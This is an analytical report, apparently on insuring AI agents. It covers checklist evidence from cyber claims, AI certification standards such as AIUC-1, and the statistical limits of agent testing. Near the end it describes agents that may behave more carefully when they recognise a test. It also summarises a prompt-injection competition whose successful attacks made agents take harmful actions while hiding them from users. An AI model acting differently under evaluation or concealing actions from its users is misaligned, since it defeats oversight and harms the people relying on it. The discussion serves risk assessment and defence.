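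False and partial answers would also weaken the measured link between answers and losses. Suppose that full multi-factor login halves a company's yearly risk from 10% to 5%, but a third of the companies that answer yes have only partly deployed it and get no benefit. The group that answers yes then has a risk of 6.7%, and the ratio of the no group's risk to the yes group's falls from 2 to 1.5. Full multi-factor login could therefore roughly halve the risk even though the measured ratio is only 1.44.

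But wrong answers of this kind can't explain a figure of 0.84, because they can move the ratio towards 1 but not past it. Chance or differences between the companies may account for the rest. For example, a company with especially valuable data has more reason to require a second login step and is also a more attractive target.

Applicants have a reason to say they have a control when cover depends on it. If International Control Services protected only its firewall with multi-factor login, as its insurer alleged, a study like Marsh McLennan's would have counted it as a company that had the control and was attacked anyway. If nobody had attacked it, the study would have counted its answer as evidence that the control works. Insurers tend to investigate answers after a loss, so they are unlikely to discover false ones from companies that never claim.

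A partial answer need not be dishonest. In May 2024, Woods discussed the attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, with a group of state insurance regulators. According to the regulators' minutes, NAIC's *Cybersecurity (H) Working Group Virtual Meeting* (2024), he said the company had multi-factor login in some places but not on the private network connection (VPN) that gives staff remote access. He also said that self-reported information remained unreliable because a simple yes or no gives too little detail.

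### What eighteen studies agree on

Woods and Seymour examined which security controls worked consistently across different sources of data. They included only studies that examined security controls in real organisations exposed to real attackers and measured an outcome that mattered to the organisation as a whole. Eighteen studies qualified, eleven from industry and seven from universities, with 128 variables between them. The studies differed too much to average their effects, so Woods and Seymour compared how each control ranked within its own study.

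Attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach, came first. A company can reduce it by hardening its systems, closing unused network ports or simplifying its technology. Patching speed came second. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim, and that those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

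Much of the risk, though, comes from things no checklist can change, such as a company's size. In a study of web-hosting companies by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The broker Gallagher Re likewise found that revenue was the best predictor of claims. A large company with good controls may well claim more often than a small one with poor controls, so an underwriter who ignored size would misinterpret the checklist.

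The evidence on moving to the cloud is also mixed. The insurer At-Bay found yearly claims from 0.19% of firms that ran Microsoft's email server themselves, 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's. IBM, however, associated moving to the cloud with more expensive data breaches. These results can both be true, since At-Bay measured how often firms claimed and IBM measured how much breaches cost.

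Arete and Cyentia found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor login does nothing to restore encrypted files. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies that use it tend to have more mature security overall, which also helps them recover. If so, a tick for multi-factor login on a checklist predicts a good outcome that the login check does not cause.

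Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control, and that the evidence does not support making any particular control compulsory. This conclusion suits their employer, Coalition, which combines insurance with security services and, they told the regulators, was trying to move away from checkbox application forms. Woods also held a post at the University of Edinburgh. The review includes Coalition's own claims report, and Woods and Seymour declared no conflict of interest.

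The ranking is still worth taking seriously. Woods and Seymour point out that the best-supported measures are maintenance work that an IT team can do from public guidance, a finding that goes against the interests of an industry that sells products. Engineers can also explain why an unpatched server that anyone can reach is dangerous, even though few of the studies were designed to test causes.

### From presence to coverage

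By 2025, asking companies whether they had a control was becoming less useful even to the broker that had relied on such questions, because the answer can't separate good risks from bad ones once nearly every company has the control. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that between the 2023 study and its 2025 update, the share of companies with endpoint detection, which monitors laptops and servers for signs of attack, rose from 82% to 91%. The share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, and multi-factor login was close to universal.

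According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), the update drew on answers from thousands of organisations and focused more on how they used each control. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of a company's computers covered by endpoint detection was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a company with full coverage would have about a 34% lower risk than one with none (1 − 0.9⁴). Phishing-resistant multi-factor login was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than weaker kinds.

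How companies used each control also mattered. Endpoint detection was associated with fewer breaches when companies let it block suspicious activity as well as report it. The same was true of security monitoring centres when they were staffed around the clock and regularly improved. For staff training, the content mattered more than the number of sessions. A checklist that records only whether a company has each control would miss these details.

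The most surprising result was that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. For a company with a yearly risk of 10%, that would mean a risk of 8.7%. The result is surprising because rehearsals are meant to limit the damage after a breach. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning also encourages better habits and stronger controls. It is at least as likely that careful organisations both hold rehearsals and look after their systems, in which case making a careless company hold a rehearsal would achieve much less.

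Even the ranking is slightly uncertain. The announcement on the broker's website ranks hardening first and response planning fifth, while the version Marsh McLennan released through Business Wire omits hardening and ranks response planning fourth. The omission is probably an editing error, but hardening was the control with the most striking result in 2023.

### What the forms leave out, and what scans can see

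A checklist can predict losses only if it includes the right questions. Of the 24 proposal forms from 2008 to 2016 that Woods and colleagues examined, 23 covered protection from malicious software and 19 covered backups, but only five covered regular testing of whether data could be restored from backups. Only one covered standard secure settings, and none covered control of administrator rights on computers. Those last two subjects had the strongest signals in the 2023 claims data.

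None of the forms asked for an inventory of devices and software, or asked how the company controls and records changes to its operations. Woods and colleagues thought insurers might be focusing on the losses they would have to pay for, or saving technical questions for interviews, which small applicants may never get.

*Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) repeated the exercise with 68 forms issued in the United States, Britain and Australia between 2016 and 2023, comparing them with ISO 27001, the American NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme. The forms covered some areas reasonably well but still neglected governance, incident response and recovery. If the 2025 claims results are right, questions about rehearsing for incidents would have been among the more useful additions.

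Outside-in scans do not rely on what the applicant reports. For Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, Marsh McLennan compared the security firm's scan data on 365,000 organisations with incidents from 2018 to 2021. It found statistically significant correlations for Bitsight's overall rating and for 13 individual measures. Patching speed had the strongest correlation of the 13. The published summary gives no effect sizes, and with so many organisations even a small difference can be statistically significant. The result therefore shows that the scans carry some information about incidents, but not how much.

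Bitsight (2022) described the study as independent, and Marsh McLennan kept its claims data to itself, but the two companies are partners. According to Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh McLennan partners with BitSight to bolster cybersecurity*, Marsh McLennan uses Bitsight's ratings in its work for clients, and the two do joint research.

A scan misses most of what happens inside the network, and a form relies on the applicant to describe it. The published studies used different companies, years and measures, so they can't show which method predicts claims better.

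The questionnaire and scan studies agree on some points, and that agreement is more persuasive than either set of results alone. Patching came out well in both. Hardening ranked highest in the questionnaire results, and scan studies found more trouble at organisations with many open ports. According to NAIC, Coalition told the regulators that businesses whose remote-desktop service was reachable from the internet were 2.5 times as likely to file a claim. An insurer can check for that exposure with a scan, without relying on the applicant's answers.

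### What carries over to an agent

The refund agent also runs on servers, uses keys and connects to databases. A criminal who steals the agent's key or breaks in through an unpatched server doesn't need to fool the model. Claims data on ordinary software are a fair guide to losses of that kind. An underwriter has good reason to ask whether the shop's tools automatically restore the agent's permissions if someone changes them, and how quickly the shop patches the software around the model.

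The findings on coverage should also apply to AI agents. A refund cap on only one of two payment routes is like multi-factor login on everything except the VPN. A filter that records suspicious emails but still passes them to the agent is like endpoint detection that reports an attack without blocking it. In both cases an applicant could truthfully say it has the control, so the underwriter needs to ask how much the control covers and what happens when it detects something.

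An underwriter is right to reward a business for updating its servers quickly, but the same reasoning does not apply to its AI model. A new version of the model can change much more than the flaw it was meant to fix, so rapid updates may not make losses less likely.

Checklists seem to predict losses partly because well-run companies do well on them. It is also unclear whether a good checklist would still be a sign of a well-run operation when the company uses an AI agent. A careful IT team will probably give the agent fewer permissions and notice odd payments sooner, but it may not know how often the agent believes a customer who falsely says a lamp arrived broken. Nobody can tell from cyber claims how much being well run helps with a model's judgement.

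The claims data leave out many of the ways an agent can fail. The Bitsight study defined an incident as a malicious attack that led to an insurance notice or claim. If a refund agent misread a policy and paid the wrong people, the data would not include the losses, because there was no attack. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, stresses that agents can cause large losses through flawed reasoning or unauthorised actions without a network breach.

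Filling this gap would take claims data on many agents. Suppose 10% of insured agents cause a loss each year and some control halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an insurer would need to observe about 430 agents with the control and 430 without it for a year. If only 2% cause a loss, it would need about 2,300 in each group. These figures assume the checklist answers are accurate and the agents do similar jobs. By the end of the year, many of the agents would also be running on a different model.

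Agents that share a model create another difficulty, because one weakness can affect all of them at once. Zhu warns that reliance on the same models and suppliers can turn local risks into correlated losses across an insurer's portfolio. If 1,000 shops use the same model and their losses have a correlation of 0.05, their data provide about as much information about the average loss rate as data from 20 independent shops would (1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.05)). A year with few losses would then be weak evidence that the price was right.

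Zhu wrote in June 2026 that public loss data on agents "remains limited". Developers' tests reveal ways agents can fail, but Zhu notes that these tests are no substitute for actuarial loss experience. He is still optimistic, because cyber insurance also developed through scenarios and estimates of exposure before insurers had many claims to study.

That history is less reassuring about the checklists. Insurers sold the first internet policies in the late 1990s, and Marsh McLennan published its comparison of answers with claims about 25 years later. In between, insurers' forms mostly left out the two subjects most strongly linked to claims. Insurers could easily make the same mistake with their first questions about agents, and they could again need years of claims to discover it.

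## What the checklists and certificates written for AI agents contain

Insurers with few claims to study and customers choosing between suppliers have to judge an agent partly by its certificates. Several bodies have written AI standards or guidance that go beyond older security checklists. Most of these documents concern how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also covers an agent's configuration and requires tests of its behaviour.

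### Standards for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001 and also covers a management system. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from an auditing firm, explains that the organisation defines this system and its roles, sets up a governance structure and identifies its AI risks and controls. If the shop applied for certification, an auditor could confirm, without sending the refund agent a test email, that someone had assessed the risk of wrongful refunds, put a manager in charge of it and reviewed it every year.

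The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of controls with separate auditing guidelines for each kind of company in the supply chain. This suits agents because the shop, its software vendor and the model supplier each control different parts. Under the control on legal compliance, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* directs the auditor to examine how the company identifies its obligations, look for certificates such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2, review contracts and audit testing records. The guidelines for AI customers cover how the customer assesses its suppliers.

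These checks examine the organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) are for companies whose platforms connect models to other systems. They also cover access management and workflow automation, which depend partly on how the system is configured. But an auditor who accepts a SOC 2 report as evidence learns nothing new about the agent.

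The American standards agency NIST offers guidance but no certification. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no direct certification path and that its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity is also guidance. NIST has also begun an AI Agent Standards Initiative. For now, auditors of agents can use NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which AIUC-1 recommends as a basis for testing. AIUC-1 still cites the 2023 edition, although NIST published a new one in March 2025.

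| Instrument | What it examines | Who checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Accredited certification body | Certificate on a three-year cycle |
| AI Controls Matrix | Organisation, some configuration | Auditor following the guidelines | Audit findings |
| NIST guidance | Nothing; it advises organisations | Nobody | No certificate |
| AIUC-1 | Organisation, configuration and behaviour | Accredited auditor, with AIUC running the tests | Certificate for 12 months |

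### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched the standard in 2025 and revises it every quarter. The requirements and controls in force in July 2026 appear in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The 51 requirements fall into six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Each requirement lists controls that a company "should" have, and most also list controls that it "may" have. The "may" controls appear to be optional. They include human approval of sensitive actions, which AIUC elsewhere calls a supplemental control.

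The table sorts all 51 requirements by what their "should" controls mainly rely on. It counts tests separately, because a test measures behaviour without restraining it.

| Domain | Configured | Learned | Organisational | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 3 (A003, A005, A008) | 1 (A006) | 4 (A001, A002, A004, A007) | 0 |
| Security | 5 (B004, B006–B009) | 3 (B002, B005, B010) | 1 (B003) | 1 (B001) |
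| Safety | 2 (C006, C009) | 4 (C003–C005, C007) | 2 (C001, C008) | 4 (C002, C010–C012) |
| Reliability | 1 (D003) | 1 (D001) | 0 | 2 (D002, D004) |
| Accountability | 3 (E009, E015, E016) | 0 | 12 (E001–E006, E008, E010–E013, E017) | 0 |
| Society | 0 | 2 (F001, F002) | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **11** | **19** | **7** |

Some requirements could go in another column. A005, for instance, covers both keeping customers' data separate and getting their consent to use it, and a company could build A006's personal-data filter from fixed patterns instead of a trained classifier. But moving a few requirements would still leave policies, plans and records as the largest group, and only about a quarter of the requirements would mainly concern limits that apply whatever the model outputs.

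Those limits include the ones a refund agent needs, and AIUC's own example is an unauthorised refund. Under requirement D003, the company restricts the agent to approved tools, checks the values passed to them, sets rate limits and transaction caps, and records every tool call. Under D004, an outside tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions or open restricted data. These requirements are much closer to what an underwriter needs than anything in a SOC 2 report. However, the standard does not set the size of the cap, so a shop with a $10,000 cap could meet the requirement as well as one with a $100 cap.

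Some requirements are less technical than they sound. A004 calls for safeguards that stop an AI system from leaking trade secrets, but its only "should" control is guidance on what people should not type into the system. Software that detects secrets in the output is a "may" control. In the society domain, the "should" controls against help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction consist of test results from the model's developer, so a company that rents its model could presumably submit the developer's report.

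The optional controls also include several that an investigator or insurer would want. B005 expects a company to filter inputs before they reach the model, but checking how often the filter wrongly blocks or passes a message is optional. Recording an agent's full chain of actions, including the values passed to its tools and any human approvals, is also optional, as is making the log tamper-evident. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board to encourage banks to keep very similar records, although its own standard apparently leaves this to the applicant.

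AIUC also treats five whole requirements as optional, and three of them concern supervision: flagging risky outputs for human review (C007), monitoring outputs across risk categories (C008), and letting users pause or stop the system (C009). A certified company must still plan for failures, and the standard lists the ability to freeze the system as an example of what the plan might include. But a customer can't assume from the certificate alone that a person reviews anything the agent does.

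### From first review to certificate

Certification has four stages, according to Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article by a member of staff at the voice software company ElevenLabs:

1. A review finds gaps between the company's practice and the standard.
2. The company closes the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the live system, looking for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and invented answers.
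4. An outside auditor evaluates the evidence.

The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and the auditing firm Schellman, list three types of evidence (adversarial tests, technical controls and policies) and say the audit report runs to about 100 pages. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Policies and interviews mostly show what the company intends to do, so a customer should ask which evidence supported each control.

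Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says that accredited auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, says that in the second stage AIUC's team also works with the company to fix gaps and develop missing policies and technical measures. AIUC may therefore test a system that its own staff helped to fix.

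The published requirements and controls call for qualified testers, tests at least every quarter, and a record of the results and repairs, but they set no pass mark. This is partly sensible, because a single failure rate would not suit both a refund agent and an agent that summarises documents. However, it means that "certified" implies no particular failure rate. A reader has to look in the audit report for the rate and for the threshold that the company and AIUC thought acceptable.

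Companies also influence what the testers look for. Each company writes its own list of risks, and requirement C012 calls for outside tests of the additional high-risk outputs on that list. If the shop lists "pays a customer who falsely says the lamp arrived broken", testers should check for it every three months. If the shop leaves it out, they may never check, because the agent would be using an approved tool within its limit.

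The certificate lasts for 12 months, provided that technical testing takes place at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Agents change often, so this is a real improvement on an annual audit. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that it found no public procedure for repairs or a grace period after a failed retest.

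Changes between tests are mainly the company's responsibility. The standard requires it to decide which changes need formal approval, including a new model or a material change to the instructions, and to run its own tests before deploying them. It gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of something that needs approval. Suppose the shop changes how order records appear to the agent, and the agent then correctly refuses 96% of fraudulent claims instead of 98%. The score has fallen by only about 2%, well under 10%, but the shop is now paying twice as many fraudulent claims. If the model supplier changes something without telling the shop, nobody there will know that there is a change to approve.

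### The ElevenLabs certificate

In February 2026 ElevenLabs became the first company with an active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Its platform runs more than three million voice agents, which other businesses use for customer support, sales and scheduling. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), certification tests a system with more than 5,000 adversarial simulations based on documented failures, including invented answers and prompt injection. Limebear gives the exact number as 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

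AIUC's announcement says the results "proved the robustness" of the product, but neither it nor Limebear's article gives the number of tests the agents passed, although Limebear writes that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category and a full audit report. A 99% pass rate would mean 58 failures. A buyer would want to know whether those were clumsy answers or leaked customer records, and whether ElevenLabs fixed them before the certificate came out. A buyer can't learn either from the number of tests alone, and even a full set of passes is limited evidence about learned behaviour. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) warns that technically rigorous evaluations can offer little useful insight if the reporting is selective or obscure.

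Neither account specifies which agents AIUC tested, on which model, or with which tools. This matters because ElevenLabs' customers decide what their agents do, so one agent may only read out opening hours while another changes bookings. The announcement says the testing made it possible for the policy to cover the actions of agents that customers deploy. But five months later AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certificates held by a supplier "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. AIUC was writing about banks, but the same applies to a shop that builds a refund agent on a certified platform.

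Customers building on the platform can get their own certificates, and Limebear writes that they start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. The Italian property website Immobiliare.it certified its voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. Much of this saving is reasonable, because there is little point in auditing the same encryption or voice software again for every customer. The audit should focus on what differs between customers, such as the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and a fast certificate is a concern only if the auditor rushed that part.

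The insurance terms are even less clear. AIUC's announcement names no insurer and gives no coverage limit, price or list of exclusions. Customers can learn from it that some insurers were willing to cover these agents, which is somewhat useful, but not how much money those insurers were willing to risk.

### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, has three objections to AIUC-1 certification. First, the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data, and AIUC-1 doesn't define an "AI agent". Second, the vendor chooses its auditor. Auditing firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser says promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. His most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates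 and sells the insurance that the certificates make available. He cites Zack Korman, a security researcher who sees conflicts of interest at every step.

AIUC has partly dealt with the first objection. In its submission, it proposes definitions of an agent and of the wider system around it, and says an assessment should list the versions, tools, permissions and limits it covered. A buyer can use that list to check a certificate's scope. The second objection also applies to SOC 2, but the accounting profession governs SOC 2 and outside bodies accredit ISO certifiers, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors.

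Zeltser compares the third problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and received inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The podcast notes likewise describe the tester as having a financial stake in the outcome.

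The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. Relying on media reports, it says AIUC designs the policies, sets prices and binds cover on behalf of a licensed insurer, and it names Beazley as one of the partners. The licensed insurer pays the claims, while AIUC earns a commission on premiums and may earn more if claims stay low. Mindgard sells a rival form of testing, so its description needs confirmation, but companies commonly sell insurance this way.

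Neither AIUC's announcement nor its submission gives the real terms, so the amounts in this example are invented. Suppose the shop pays $10,000 a year for cover, AIUC keeps $2,000 as commission, and it receives another $500 if losses stay low. If the agent causes a $200,000 loss, the insurer pays $200,000 and AIUC loses its $500 bonus. An insurer that kept paying for failures of certified agents would raise its prices or end the partnership, and AIUC would then lose much of its business. But that would take several bad years, and AIUC receives income from certificates and premiums right away.

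The reply also applies only to certified agents that AIUC insures. Companies buy the certificate and the insurance separately, as Mindgard points out. If a company buys only the certificate, AIUC pays nothing when the agent fails, though the failure damages AIUC's reputation.

So AIUC has a stronger reason to be careful than a credit rating agency had, but a weaker one than an insurer that pays for the losses. The licensed insurer has the most reason to check the tests, and it would be reassuring to know that it sees the full results and can order its own tests. AIUC acknowledged part of the problem when it disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assessors or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence".

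The companies that helped write the standard also have interests in it. ElevenLabs gives technical advice on the requirements for voice agents and was the first voice company to earn the certificate. Its engineers probably know more than most about how voice agents fail, so excluding them would be odd, but customers can't treat the voice requirements as disinterested.

### What a certificate leaves for the insurer to ask

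An underwriter who accepts the certificate still has to estimate the size of a possible loss. AIUC's submission suggests what to ask for. It recommends that financial institutions and their regulators keep track of:

- the number and type of financial actions an agent can start
- the highest value and speed of its transactions
- the amount and sensitivity of the records it can open
- the people and companies it can contact
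- the systems and suppliers it depends on
- how many institutions or departments share the same model, platform or data source
- how long it takes to detect, contain and reverse a mistake

For the refund agent, an outsider can check the answers to most of these, such as $100 a refund and, if the shop has set a daily limit, $2,000 a day. It is harder to check how long the shop would take to detect a mistake. If the shop reviews its refunds every Friday, a fault that starts on Saturday could cost $14,000 before anyone notices. If it reviewed them every evening, the most it could lose would be about $2,000, but its certificate could be the same.

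The insurer's exclusions also affect the certificate's value. A policy might cover an agent that gives a customer incorrect information, which is the example in AIUC's announcement, but exclude fraud by customers. It would then not pay for the lamp that was never broken, however well the agent did in its tests. But if the shop's ordinary cyber policy covers only attacks on its network, or excludes losses caused by AI, the certificate could be valuable simply because it gives the shop access to a policy that covers the agent's mistakes. The shop has to read both policies to know which case it is in.

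Changes to the agent can also leave a gap in cover. International Control Services lost its policy in a dispute over which parts of its network had multi-factor login. A shop could have a similar dispute if its agent was certified with two tools and had a third by the time of the loss. AIUC's submission counts a new tool, a new model or a higher transaction limit as a material change that should prompt a reassessment of the affected controls. If an insurer adopted that list as a condition of cover, the shop would need to report such changes when it made them, not at the next quarterly test.

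## What tests can show about learned behaviour

An insurer can verify the refund cap with one search of the payment records, but it can only estimate how often the agent pays out on a false story about a broken lamp. That estimate has to come from tests, in which someone sends the agent emails, counts the wrongful refunds and uses the count to predict how the agent will handle future customers' emails. The reliability of the prediction depends on the number of tests and, even more, on how closely the test emails resemble the ones the agent will receive.

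### Five thousand clean runs

Suppose testers send 5,000 emails to a copy of the refund agent and it makes no wrongful refund. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

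The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. For 5,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.06%. If the shop handles 100,000 conversations a year, a perfect test result is compatible with up to 60 wrongful refunds a year.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

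At $80 each, 60 wrongful refunds cost the shop $4,800, which it can probably absorb, but it could not tolerate an agent that emailed the customer database to a stranger 60 times. For a failure that serious, the shop might want a rate below one in a million, which takes about three million clean runs to show. If a run costs 10 cents, those three million runs cost $300,000, compared with $500 for the 5,000 runs.

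A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs. An agent that failed once in 5,000 runs therefore has a bound of 0.095%, much lower than the 1% bound for an agent with no failures in 300 runs. A buyer choosing between "100% passed" and "99.98% passed" should ask how many runs each agent had before preferring the first.

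The bound for any one kind of failure depends on how many tests cover it. The 5,835 tests behind the ElevenLabs certificate cover 14 risk categories, or about 417 tests each on average. Even if the agent passed every test in a category of that size, the upper bound on the rate of that kind of failure would be about 0.7%.

All of this assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they catch only half of the wrongful refunds, 5,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as 2,500 would, and the bound doubles to 0.12%. Grading agents correctly is hard. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service test set because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, from researchers at the company Centific, re-examined 84 passes that agents had earned on a test of professional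 work. It checked whether the test's own grader gave the same result a second time, the records showed the agent working out the answer, the agent's final report was true and repeated runs agreed. Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions, as did 42.2% of 180 passes on a second test set. A pass could fall short merely because nobody could rerun the grader, so these figures don't mean that most of the answers were wrong, but they do mean that passes are weaker evidence than they appear until someone has checked the grading.

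### When the tests stop resembling the work

Testers rarely write 5,000 separate stories. They might write 50 and have a model reword each one 100 times. If the agent treats every version of a story alike, the shop has only 50 independent tests, and the bound is about 6%. The effective number of independent tests is usually between 50 and 5,000. With a correlation of 0.2 between versions of the same story, it is about 240 (5,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2)), and the bound is about 1.25%.

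Rewording test tasks is still useful. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task and, in separate tests, made tools fail at random and changed the data format. Most of the models handled the broken tools and new formats well, but many were sensitive to wording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" could lead to different results. A good test set for the refund agent needs many stories, each worded in several ways.

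The mix of emails can also change after the test. Suppose the testers copied the shop's emails from the spring, when 1% of them concerned gifts. Only 50 of the 5,000 tests are about gifts, so even if all 50 are clean, the bound for gift emails is about 6%. In December the shop has 10,000 conversations, 2,000 of them about gifts. Under the overall bound of 0.06%, the shop would expect at most six wrongful refunds that month, but the gift conversations alone could lead to 120. Testers can prevent this by asking the shop what it expects over the year and deliberately testing more of the rare cases, but they can't do this for uses the shop has not thought of yet.

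When a supplier changes the model, some of the old test evidence usually still applies because the two versions have much in common, but there is no formula for how much. The strict approach, which is too pessimistic in practice, is to restart the count of clean runs from zero. A better model also does not improve in every respect. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. A shop that moves to a larger model may therefore get fewer errors overall but less predictable handling of any one email. To show a failure rate below 0.01% for every version, it needs 30,000 clean runs each time. AIUC-1's quarterly tests at least limit how long an old result can stand.

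The bound also assumes that the agent acts in a test as it does at work. A capable model might be able to tell the two apart, because test emails may come from placeholder addresses and refer to customers with no history. It may have learned to be more careful with material that looks like an exercise, without any intention to deceive. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the 5,000 tests and is more careful in those. Only the other 500 are then evidence of how it treats real customers, and the bound for its ordinary behaviour rises to 0.6%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no bound on that behaviour.

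The testers don't know what share of the tests the agent recognises, so they can't correct for it. Running more tests of the same kind repeats the same error. They can make the tests harder to distinguish from real work. For example, the shop could feed last year's emails to a copy of the agent, with the order records as they stood at the time and the refund function disconnected from the bank.

### Steady averages, unsteady cases

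An agent's overall score can stay almost the same from run to run while its handling of individual cases changes. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran one agent five times on 32 test points. Its average quality score was 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Yet the agent passed 15 of the test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers had picked a mid-range model because they expected it to be unsteady, so a stronger one might well have been more consistent.

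Five runs are also too few to show that the 15 are reliable. If the agent passed a test point in all five runs, the upper bound on its failure rate there is still 45%. This is the exact calculation (1 − 0.05^(1/5)), because the approximation 3/n is too rough for so few runs.

Inconsistency can lose the shop money because customers can try again. If the agent rejects a particular false claim 80% of the time, a customer who submits it five times has a 67% chance of a refund (1 − 0.8⁵). The shop could prevent this with a configured rule that allows only one decision per order, but it would first have to know that the problem existed.

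*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability as the probability that an agent succeeds in all k of k runs of a task, averaged across tasks. This can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half the tasks in a test set and succeeds half the time at the rest. Its average success rate is 75%, and its chance of five successes in a row, averaged across tasks, is 52% (the average of 1 and 0.5⁵). Raising the average success rate to the fifth power would wrongly give 24%. An underwriter therefore has to ask for the results of each repeated task.

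Small risks at each step add up over a long task. Suppose each step an agent takes has a 0.06% chance of going seriously wrong. A five-step refund then goes seriously wrong 0.3% of the time. If the shop later has the agent reconcile its monthly accounts, which takes 500 steps, something goes seriously wrong in 26% of months (1 − 0.9994⁵⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which isn't really true, because an agent may notice and repair an early mistake, or build on it and make everything after it worse. Trout and colleagues warn that a refusal that holds at the first message often weakens by the tenth. If so, single-message tests will make the agent look safer than it is.

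Testers can avoid this problem by running whole tasks at their real length. But long tests are expensive, so they run fewer of them, and the bound is loosest for the tasks in which risks compound the most.

### Attackers look for the worst case

The test emails so far have been a sample of what ordinary customers send, but an attacker sends whatever he thinks will work and changes it when it fails. The agent could handle 99.94% of ordinary emails correctly and still fail every time on one sentence that no ordinary customer would write.

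Public competitions give some idea of what determined attackers can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants planted prompt injections in messages, files and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as an assistant that reads email or an agent that repairs code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

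Participants' attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. As with the shop's email filter, even a low success rate makes at least one success likely over many attempts. At 0.5%, 500 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

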